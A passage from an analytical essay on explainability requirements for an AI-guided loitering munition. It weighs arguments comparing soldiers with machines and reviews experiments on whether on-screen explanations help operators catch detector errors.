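A well-supported explanation might also reduce the number of trials needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes conservative Bayesian inference, a method that combines test results with the assessor's confidence before testing. It uses the least favourable starting beliefs that are compatible with what the assessor is prepared to assert. Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the failure rate is at most 0.01 per cent, and wants to be 95 per cent sure that it is no higher than 0.1 per cent. In the least favourable case, the rate is either exactly 0.01 per cent or just above 0.1 per cent.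 After n independent trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence is

θ(0.9999)ⁿ / [θ(0.9999)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(0.999)ⁿ]

The assessor needs 5,710 trials if θ is 0.1, 3,270 if it is 0.5 and 1,731 if it is 0.8. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) cautions that the other evidence would have to support very strong beliefs. Saliency maps centred on turrets couldn't justify raising θ from 0.5 to 0.8, because such maps often look right for the wrong reasons. A long series of experiments in which engineers covered turrets and replaced mud with tarmac might justify it. Those experiments are also tests, so an army that wants to rely on performance alone would still have good reason to run them.

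Explanations are therefore most valuable where the army has no access to the conditions in which the weapon will be used, as with a future enemy's disguises or a country it cannot photograph. If engineers discover that the detector responds to tyres, they can test it on farms, where tyres hold down the covers on silage heaps, before the first winter of a war. Otherwise, a munition may hit a heap with a farmer beside it before the army learns of the problem from its monitoring.

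## The argument that human soldiers cannot be explained either

Armies have always relied on people whose decisions nobody can fully explain. Suppose a commander sends a scout with a shoulder-fired missile into the fields where the example munition would fly. The scout sees a vehicle at the edge of a field, decides it is a tank and fires. Nobody can trace how the scout's brain reached that decision, but the attack may be lawful. If an army may use the scout, it seems odd to forbid the munition because nobody can explain its detector.

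The argument has three premises:

1. Commanders lawfully send soldiers to find and attack targets, although nobody can read the soldiers' brains.
2. Soldiers can give reasons for what they did, but those reasons are often an unreliable guide to what caused the decision.
3. Soldiers and weapons do not differ in any way that would justify demanding a better explanation of the weapon.

If all three claims are true, a ban on unexplained weapons applies a double standard. Hardly anyone disputes that soldiers' brains are unreadable. Psychologists have tested how well people can explain their own choices. Philosophers disagree mainly about whether soldiers and weapons differ in relevant ways.

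### How well people explain their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, and sometimes don't know that something has influenced them. *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* retells one of the experiments. Passers-by in a shopping centre compared four pairs of nylon stockings without knowing they were identical. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one, but when the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of one related experiment found that its subjects had some access to their mental processes.

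*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports a later experiment in which 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at once, or 13 per cent. Counting every other sign of detection, including what they said in interviews afterwards, raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to choose. Even with unlimited time and faces that looked quite different, they immediately noticed no more than 27 per cent of the swaps.

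The researchers call this choice blindness. Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, for example that the woman had smiled, when the woman in the swapped photograph was solemn. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real choices. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, extended the research to the taste of jam and the smell of tea. Sauerland (2014), in *This is the person you selected*, considers choice blindness in eyewitnesses who identify a face, a task closer to recognising a target.

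A person's confident explanation can therefore resemble the saliency map that looked the same for a husky and a flute. But these experiments show only that people can explain choices they never made. They don't show that most ordinary explanations are false, a conclusion Johansson and colleagues mention only as a "radical reading" of their results. Choosing the more attractive face also has no right answer and no consequences. The experiments are a good reason to distrust a scout's account of a split-second recognition, but a weaker reason to distrust a commander's account of an attack planned over several hours, which can be checked against maps and written orders.

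### What the double-standard argument allows

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues made the best-known version of the argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), which is about decisions such as bail, parole and loans, not weapons. Among other things, they criticised a 2018 report in which a committee of the British House of Lords opposed deploying any AI system that substantially affects someone's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation. Zerilli and colleagues point out that people don't meet this standard. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may search for a precedent to justify it afterwards, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable.

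Zerilli and colleagues base their own proposal on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by how something is designed, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday night because she is saving for a house, her friends understand her decision without hearing about her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of algorithms should resemble this one and leave out the internal workings. They would accept a list of how much each factor counted, or a statement of what would have changed the result. For the munition, such a statement might be that it would not have dived if the turret had been hidden.

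Zerilli and colleagues' argument is about the form of explanations. They support a right to have algorithmic decisions explained, so anyone who cites them against every explainability rule for weapons goes further than they do. They think the standard should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides. When the stakes are high, they want certification beforehand, independent reviews, and continued monitoring of results. In war, this would mean strict checks on both the scout and the munition, mostly on their performance.

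Zerilli and colleagues mention lethal autonomous weapons only to exclude them from one of their comparisons. They assume prejudice is less deeply built into algorithms than into people, except in tools deliberately designed to harm groups of people.

Bonezzi (2022) reports evidence of the double standard from three experiments, in which people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, the researchers attribute this to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide. Their results explain why the demand for explainable machines is popular, but the demand could still be justified even if it comes from a mistaken belief.

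### Dogs and their handlers

Wood bases his proposal for dedicated handlers on a comparison with military dogs. The handler of a combat assault dog has no access to the dog's reasons but can usually predict what it will do. An animal psychologist may know more about what drives dogs in general but predict this one less well. Wood can distinguish at least six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy. One kind means that Buddy has found food nearby, and Wood must put him on the leash in case the food is poisonous. Wood could tell a stranger that this sniffing is faster and more frantic than usual, but that would be little help to someone who doesn't know how Buddy usually sniffs.

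The comparison with a dog shows that people can predict behaviour they can't explain, and that an explanation may not help them predict it. The comparison fits the munition less well. Buddy's sniffing changes before he does anything, which warns his owner. The detector may give a tractor and a tank the same score of 0.88, and nothing in its output would distinguish them. A handler can also often call a dog back, but the munition may be out of radio contact.

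Holland Michel observed that people who send a drone to map unfamiliar tunnels can't know exactly what it will do, because they don't know what it will find there. Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers. He thinks we should ask whether we can predict what the drone or the soldier will do in a given situation, and he considers a fully deterministic program more predictable than a person. This is right for the example detector if a "situation" is an exact set of pixels. But a commander has to think in broader terms, such as a muddy field at dusk, and Wood's claim is less clearly right for situations described that way.

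Wood acknowledges a gap in the law on animals in combat, but thinks it reasonable to hold handlers responsible for their dogs' mistakes. An army could adopt the same rule for the munition without explaining any of its detections.

### Shared concepts and common sense

A commander can tell the scout to attack armoured vehicles without explaining much more, because the scout knows that standing in mud doesn't make something a tank and that a silage heap covered with old tyres isn't a vehicle. The scout may mistake a tractor for a tank in fog, but the commander can foresee this because the commander might make the same mistake.

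Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* develops this into a general reply. He accepts that human decisions are opaque, but argues that the processes behind them evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so we know roughly what to expect. AI systems learn from different data for different purposes, and they change quickly. His extreme example is the fear that an AI might carry out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human would choose to do. He also argues that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, while AI may produce new forms of racism that are harder to notice. A detector that treats mud as evidence of armour is a modest example of the same problem.

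Hill calls human decision processes safe, which seems too generous to soldiers. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which soldiers admitted to committing, or seeing and not reporting, what the paper calls a "staggering" number of war crimes. It argues that an autonomous weapon only has to do better than the average soldier. However, armies have long used training and discipline to limit the harm from soldiers' fear, revenge and exhaustion, and they have much less experience with a detector's mistakes.

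Hill's reply supports predictability more than explainability. He concedes that opaque AI might not differ from humans in a relevant way if there were only one kind, it changed slowly, and people had observed it long enough to find it as predictable as a human. By this reasoning, an army could accept a detector it couldn't explain if the detector had not changed for years and its mistakes were familiar.

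Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, object to the comparison with people for a different reason. They doubt that some image networks can be explained in terms of beliefs and reasons. In their hypothetical example, a network recognises dogs using a feature calculated as the seventh power of one pixel value, divided by the cube of a second, then multiplied by a third and by the cube root of a fourth. Nobody can restate this as a belief such as "dogs have four legs". Knowing that a bluer pixel would have changed one result doesn't help much either, because the same change may make no difference in another picture.

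This objection is strong against explaining the munition as if it were a scout, but less convincing against experiments on larger parts of the image. If covering the turret lowers the score in nearly all of several hundred pictures, engineers can make useful predictions from this without attributing beliefs to the detector. Günther and Kasirzadeh would rely instead on explanations of the network's design, but a description of the detector's layers and training would not explain to an officer why one vehicle scored 0.88.

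### Questioning, refusal and punishment

A commander can ask the scout before the mission how to tell a tank from a combine harvester, and an investigator can ask afterwards why the scout fired. Choice blindness is a reason to check the scout's answers against other evidence, especially since listeners easily accept weak explanations. In a 1978 study that Zerilli and colleagues cite, people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if they gave a reason, even the empty one that they had to make copies.

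But giving a reason can also affect what a person does next. In later choice-blindness experiments, people who had defended a swapped choice tended to make that choice when asked again. In one study of policy opinions, the shift in opinion often lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons. A scout who tells the commander that a long barrel is the sign of a tank has therefore made a sort of commitment, and other soldiers can object if the scout later fires at something without a barrel. A written explanation attached to a detector's output does not affect what the detector identifies next.

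Engineers can, however, test the detector in ways that nobody can test a scout. They can repeat a covering experiment on the same frame a thousand times without earlier trials affecting later ones. This gives some support to an explainability requirement. If soldiers have to account for their decisions, an army can reasonably expect its engineers to run the experiments that come closest to questioning a soldier.

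The scout can also refuse to fire. Soldiers have a duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, and a scout ordered to destroy every tracked vehicle in the valley may see a family sheltering under one and hold fire. The munition dives whenever the score is above 0.80, and would do so even if engineers could explain every score perfectly. This difference is therefore a reason to keep a person able to stop the attack, or to use the munition only where civilians are very unlikely to be present, rather than a reason to require explanations.

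Another difference is that an army can court-martial the scout but not the munition. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need the threat of punishment because, unlike machines, they have motives that can lead them to do wrong. This is a fair reply if punishment is only a deterrent, but victims and their families may also want someone to be held responsible for a wrongful death. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could reasonably be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, and that international law should therefore prohibit such weapons.

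Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, replies that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame for wrongful killing by these weapons. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would need to respond to human expressions of blame. The example munition could not respond to blame or learn from it, so the commander, the reviewer and the designers have to answer for the strike. The argument from punishment therefore supports clear rules on human responsibility. It supports explanations only indirectly, when people need to know what went wrong to decide who was at fault.

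### Copies that make the same mistake

Soldiers differ from one another, but every munition from the same batch carries the same detector. Suppose 200 scouts each come across a silage heap, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking it for a vehicle. On average two will, and the chance that ten or more will is below one in 10,000. Then suppose 200 munitions each fly over such a heap, and there is a 1 per cent chance that their detector has learned to treat these heaps as vehicles. The average number of mistakes is again two, but either all 200 munitions make the mistake or none do.

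The contrast is less sharp in practice, because scouts who learned from the same recognition cards or received the same false intelligence may all make the same mistake, while differences in light and angle may keep some of the munitions from making it. Zerilli and colleagues also argue that human decisions, like algorithms, can affect people on a large scale. A supreme court's ruling binds everyone in the country, and whoever orders an army into battle affects thousands of lives. They conclude that the size of the possible harm should set the standard for both people and machines.

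Copying also makes the munition easier to test, because a result for one copy applies to all the others, while testing one scout tells an army little about the next. The danger of repeated mistakes is mainly a reason to test the detector thoroughly and to limit how many munitions an army launches at once. It could launch ten and see what they hit before deciding whether to launch the other 190.

### Acting for the right reasons

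Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons would be morally objectionable even if they made moral decisions as well as people do, because they cannot act for the right reasons. One comparison they use is with a racist soldier who kills only lawful targets but does so out of hatred. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to war, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think a machine that has no reasons at all raises a similar worry. They accept that other considerations could outweigh this objection, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

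*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) answers that real soldiers are only likely, not certain, to act for the right reasons, and argues that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to them. Only ideal soldiers would be better than the weapon in this respect, and even then the lives the weapon could save might count in its favour. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also considers the 2015 argument unsound. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a machine or a soldier does the killing.

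Another possible answer is that the commander's reasons are the ones that count, as they are when a gun crew fires a shell. This is plausible if the commander sends the munition against a particular tank company. It is less plausible if the munition may attack any armoured vehicle it finds during a long flight, because the commander then has a reason to attack vehicles of that kind but has never considered the one it hits.

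Explaining the detector would not settle the dispute. A perfectly faithful saliency map would show that the turret raised the score, but not that the munition had a moral reason to attack. An anti-radiation missile is easy to explain, but it has no moral reasons either. The objection of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser is therefore an argument for having a person choose the target, not for a rule about explainability.

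### A weapon is an instrument

The law already treats the scout and the munition differently. Article 36 requires states to review new weapons but not new recruits. The scout has legal duties and rights. Günther and Kasirzadeh suggest that a right to privacy may protect people from intrusive forms of transparency that are acceptable for machines. Engineers can examine every value inside the detector without wronging anyone.

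Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people design algorithms and can change them far more easily than brains. This makes people more responsible for what an algorithm does than for what other people decide. They conclude that algorithms should by default meet a higher standard, and that designers should make important decisions as transparent as they reasonably can.

Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, in which 189 people died. A faulty sensor reported the wrong angle, and an automatic system pushed the aircraft's nose down. An explanation that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing would leave out the design fault, which was the system's heavy reliance on a single sensor. Engineers need to know about the sensor to prevent another crash.

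This is the best argument for an explainability requirement, because it gives a reason to treat weapons and soldiers differently. But it doesn't support a requirement to explain everything. A reviewer can approve a rifle based on tests of its accuracy and effects, without a complete theory of how the powder burns. The crash shows why engineers need to find the cause when an instrument fails. If the munition dives at a harvester during trials, its designers should have to look for the cause and show that correcting it prevents the failure, but they could leave thousands of correct detections unexplained.

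Günther and Kasirzadeh also accept exceptions to the higher standard, for example where it would prevent an opaque but powerful algorithm from achieving a breakthrough. For the munition, this would be an unexplained detector that led to far fewer attacks on civilian vehicles than scouts make. Zerilli and colleagues, despite their general position, think a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and fair than people. Apart from efficiency, they see little reason to adopt a machine that is no better than the people it replaces. An army could apply this to the munition by requiring it to hit fewer civilian vehicles than scouts do in the same trials, and counting the hits.

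## Whether showing explanations to operators improves their decisions

An operator who can stop the example munition's dive may catch a mistake by the detector. Researchers have run many experiments on whether an on-screen explanation helps people catch mistakes or, as Wood fears, only makes them more willing to approve. Most of these experiments involved civilians doing tasks online, and very few involved soldiers choosing targets.

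### Accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition of appropriate reliance as people's ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination". People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. Automation bias is the general tendency to over-rely on machines, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer one's own judgement even when the program's is better.

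Higher trust is therefore not a success in itself. Suppose the munition's detector identifies 100 vehicles as targets, of which 80 are armoured vehicles and 20 are civilian. Operators who see the video, the box and the score let 60 of the 80 correct attacks and 8 of the 20 wrong ones continue. Operators who also see heat maps trust the detector more, and let 72 correct attacks and 14 wrong ones continue. The share of right decisions rises from 72 to 78 per cent, but the munition hits 14 civilian vehicles instead of 8. Anyone who measured only trust, agreement or overall accuracy would call the heat maps a success. An assessor has to count the two kinds of mistake separately, and the army has to decide how many valid targets it is willing to miss to avoid one wrong strike.

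Researchers learn more if people decide once before seeing the AI's advice and again after. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares drone operators' decisions before and after they use displays that warn of cyberattacks. This comparison distinguishes people who correct a mistake because of good advice from people who give up a right answer because of bad advice.

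### Labels in a shoot/don't-shoot task

The experiment closest to the munition operator's task took place in 2024 at the Australian Defence Force Academy. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports that 81 cadets each played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect a reconnaissance team 500 metres away. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a person appeared with a rifle or a camera, or with a gun or a phone. The cadet could click a mouse to shoot or let the clip end. Some clips carried text labels like those of a commercial vision-AI tool, and some of the labels were wrong.

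The first 54 cadets saw clear footage and decided correctly 77.6 per cent of the time. The labels had made no difference, so the researchers suspected that the clips were too easy and darkened and blurred them for another 27 cadets. Correct decisions fell to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no significant effect. The object the person carried mattered far more. The camera had an unusual shape, and many cadets shot the person holding it. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that cadets who saw clear footage of someone in military dress with a wrong label had a 94 per cent chance of deciding correctly if the person held the rifle, and a 32 per cent chance if the person held the camera.

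Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested labels that tell a gunner what an object is, not explanations of why the software identified it that way. Their result is also weak evidence that labels make no difference in combat. Wrong labels were as common as correct ones across the 24 clips, so it was sensible for a cadet to ignore them all. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. Some also found the clips slow, and a gunner with 20 seconds and a fairly clear view needs little help. The second group was also small. For the blurred clips with the rifle and the camera, the estimated effect of a correct label is compatible with anything from cutting the odds of a correct decision by a third to doubling them.

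The cadets' reports were a poor guide to their behaviour. In 45 per cent of the answers about wrong labels in the blurred clips, cadets said the label had negatively affected their decision, although it had no significant effect in the statistical model. Cadets also remained highly confident in their wrong decisions. An army therefore shouldn't choose a display by asking operators whether it helped them.

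### Advice about aircraft and drone targets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a faster task. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. In each of ten rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

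People with the least background in AI changed their answer after about 20 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. However, people are right to change a wrong answer after good advice, so these rates measure how often each group followed the algorithm but not whether it did so too often.

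Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured responses to good and bad algorithmic advice separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the algorithm was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as skill in the practice rounds. This is encouraging for armies that train their operators, but the study can't establish that training caused the difference, because the cadets were volunteers and did the task in 2025, three years after the public.

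The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is doubtful because it counts people as following advice only if they switched to it. The number of trials is about what all the easier rounds with an algorithm would produce, so many of the supposed rejections were probably by people who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

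Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers told them the adviser had been extensively tested as when they said it was still in testing. Information about testing evidently affects future officers, even when nobody explains the adviser's outputs to them. It didn't help them in this experiment, because the adviser described as extensively tested was no more likely to be right.

Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes's downing of an airliner as a case of algorithm aversion. They say the cruiser's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew overrode it. Wood blames the disaster partly on overconfidence in the system. Because the case has been used to support opposite lessons, it is a risky basis for a policy on what to show operators.

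A wrong cue can do more damage when people have less time before it appears. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, put 17 people in a virtual-reality simulation of a drone flight in poor visibility. A marker over each object turned red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not, and the participant had 2.5 seconds to respond. With a fast AI, people were correct 87.1 per cent of the time when its cues were right and 50.2 per cent, about chance, when they were wrong. When a slower AI gave wrong cues after a delay, people were correct 61.1 per cent of the time.

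Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to the delay, which gave people time to form their own impression first. This is plausible, but the slower AI was also more accurate overall, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. The researchers also combined the individual answers into simulated teams of eight. Teams with wrong cues from the fast AI reached only 74 per cent accuracy, because the same cue had misled many members at once, while teams with the slower AI reached 100 per cent. A second operator of the munition who sees the same label at the same moment may therefore add little protection.

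### The DARPA programme

The US military's research agency, DARPA, paid for the largest effort to find out whether explanations help users. According to *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), the agency drew up the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 to help end users better understand, trust and effectively manage AI systems. Gunning and Aha (2019) write in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* that the research teams measured how well users understood a system, how much they trusted it and how well they did their task.

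The programme had 12,700 participants, about 1,900 of them supervised, according to programme slides published by the National Academies. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions over those that gave only decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need the help. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who worked on the programme, concluded that developers must tailor explanations closely to the scenario.

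An army should give little weight to what users preferred, because people may like a display that makes them no better at the task. The slides also present it as a gain that users trusted a self-driving system more when they could give it advice. For a weapon, this would be a gain only if operators also rejected more of the wrong detections. The finding about difficulty is more useful, because it suggests that a heat map will do little to help an operator who can see a combine harvester clearly.

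### When explanations make people agree

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve people's decisions. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that when an AI is more accurate than the people using it, anything that persuades them to agree with it will raise their score, even if they haven't learned to recognise its mistakes. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, people with an AI and its explanations 74.6 per cent, and the AI alone 87.0 per cent.

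Bansal and colleagues chose tasks in which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school entrance test. For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent. Those who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI reached 88 per cent. Explanations also brought no significant gain over confidence scores in the other two tasks.

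Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. This improved their decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, but the average hid both effects. The book reviews were a partial exception. Explanations there improved decisions by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious to people. Highlights chosen by a person did not lead to significantly better decisions about the reviews than computed ones, which suggests that better explanation methods alone wouldn't solve the problem.

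Later work has mostly supported this result. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that neither written nor visual explanations significantly improved people's ability to follow an AI only when it was right. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) notes that explanations were ineffective in some studies and increased over-reliance in others. Misleading explanations can be worse than none. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites an experiment in which 41 participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust an AI's wrong decisions when a misleading explanation came with them. An operator could easily receive such an explanation, because saliency maps can misrepresent how the network made its choice.

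People may also agree with an AI because they never examine its explanation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to make people think first. They showed 199 participants photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient.

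| What participants saw | Right, all questions | Right, when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI, when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion and explanation on request, after answering, or after a wait | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Making people think first reduced over-reliance on the AI without lowering their overall score. But when the AI was wrong, even these participants did much worse than people who had no AI. People who trusted the AI more tended to follow more of its mistakes.

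The middle row is a serious warning for the munition, because an operator with a veto is there mainly to catch errors. Designers might see the overall score rise from 42 to 56 per cent and approve a display whose users caught hardly any of the AI's errors.

### Why some explanations help

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. On this view, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. They tested this using mazes with four possible exits, one of them correct. An AI that was right 80 per cent of the time suggested an exit, and for half of the 340 participants in the first study it also highlighted its path.

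In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, it reduced over-reliance, because following a coloured line is far easier than solving the maze. Written directions such as "left, up, right" took more effort to check and were no better than giving no explanation. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers paid 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze.

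The most successful design made mistakes easy to see. Whenever the AI's path went through a wall, the rest of the path appeared in blue, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was very small, but the result makes sense, since anyone who notices that the path crosses a wall has no reason to accept it.

A saliency map has nothing like the maze's wall to show the operator quickly that it is wrong. Whether the map highlights the vehicle or the mud, the operator still has to identify the object, which was the original problem. An outline labelled "gun barrel" would be easier to check in a clear picture, though no easier in dust. The maze experiments are therefore good evidence that explanations help when people can quickly prove them wrong, but much weaker evidence that saliency maps help.

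An explanation that takes four seconds to examine may be worth the time for an intelligence analyst with ten minutes, but it would use up most of the six seconds the munition's operator has. Time pressure may partly explain why wrong cues had such a large effect in the drone simulation but none that the researchers could detect in the Australian clips, where the cadets had time to rely on their own eyes.

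Whether people and AI do better together also depends on which is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each difference as a fraction of the spread of individual scores (Hedges' g). People with an AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

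Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research group. In sorting bird photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. An operator who can recognise farm machinery from above might catch more errors than one who has taken a course in neural networks but can't.

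Across the 106 experiments, displays with explanations did not lead to significantly better or worse results than displays without them, and the same was true of confidence scores. This is the best single summary of the civilian evidence, but it compares experiments that also differed in many other ways. An average near zero could hide benefits in hard, checkable tasks and harm in others. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a heat map will help and should have to show that it does.

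An AI's accuracy also affects how much people over-rely on it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. In laboratory studies, participants usually see the AI make a mistake every four or five questions. An operator whose munition has been right 99 times in a row may watch far less carefully, so the laboratory figures may understate over-reliance on a good detector.

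### Display choices an assessor can test

An assessor could run these experiments on the munition's own display, using recorded flights in which every vehicle's identity is known. One group of operators would see the video with a plain box, a second would also see the score, and a third would see the score and a heat map. The assessor would then compare how often each group let an attack on a civilian vehicle continue and how often it stopped an attack on a tank. If the plain display leads to wrong strikes on 20 per cent of the civilian vehicles and the heat map is expected to halve that rate, each group needs to make about 200 decisions about civilian vehicles for a good chance of detecting the difference. Each group needs more if a few operators make many of the decisions, because one person's mistakes are not independent of each other.

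The confidence score is the simplest way to show uncertainty, if someone has checked it against real outcomes. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites an experiment in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but did not by themselves improve joint decisions. It also cites a finding that people sometimes did better when the researchers exaggerated the AI's confidence. An army would be unwise to copy this, since inflated scores could also persuade operators to accept wrong detections. The display could instead show a trial result for the current conditions, such as "on wet ground, 1 in 20 tractors marked as armoured".

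Operators might also learn what the scores mean through practice. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes a nine-minute online experiment that tested whether people can do this. In one version, the AI was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence. An assessor could adapt this design by giving operators feedback on recorded flights and then checking whether they had learned to distrust a high score over wet ground.

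Another option is to withhold the detector's label until the operator has looked at the video and said what the object is. The experiments with meals and drones both give this some support. Six seconds is too short for this, but a loitering munition could circle for another half-minute while the operator forms a judgement, and dive only if the operator and the detector agree. Some targets would drive away or shoot the munition down in the meantime. If there are two operators, each should decide before seeing the other's answer, and at least one should decide before seeing the label.

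The munition also continues its dive unless the operator stops it. In the military experiments described above, participants had to click to shoot or press a button to identify a target, so we can infer little from the results about an operator who fails to press a stop button because of distraction or fatigue. An assessor should compare the veto with a display that aborts the dive unless the operator confirms it. With confirmation, a moment's inattention leads to a missed target instead of a civilian's death, although operators may get used to pressing "confirm" without looking.

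Designers could also imitate the blue path in the maze by making it obvious when something is wrong. The display might change the colour of the box when the munition leaves its approved conditions, for instance by flying over farmland at harvest time. This warning needs no explanation of the network, and the operator can check it against a map. It wouldn't catch mistakes within the approved conditions, so operators would have to learn that mistakes are still possible when the box is its usual colour.

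Finally, an army can seed known errors into training flights by inserting recordings in which the detector has wrongly marked a tractor or an ambulance as a target. If 1 per cent of the detector's detections are wrong, an assessor would need about 20,000 ordinary detections to see 200 mistakes. Seeding produces them much sooner and also shows whether operators stay alert. If an operator stops all of 29 independent seeded errors, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that the operator would miss fewer than 10 per cent of such errors.

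The seeded errors have to be fairly rare and look like ordinary detections. If one detection in five is false, operators will be more suspicious than they would be in service, and the test will make the display look more effective than it is. Too many errors could also teach operators to reject good detections, as the Australian cadets said they had come to distrust correct labels after seeing a wrong one. The assessor should therefore also count how many real tanks the operators reject. If a heat map doesn't reduce the number of seeded errors that operators accept, designers should remove it from the operator's screen and leave it to the engineers, who have time to test the ideas they get from it.

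## What investigators need after a wrong strike

Even with a good display, an operator will sometimes let a wrong detection through, and nobody can stop a munition that has lost its radio link. Suppose the example munition dives at a lorry on a muddy farm track and kills the driver, who was taking steel pipes to a building site. The army has to find out what happened to prevent another such strike and to decide whether anyone should answer for the death.

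### Reconstructing the strike

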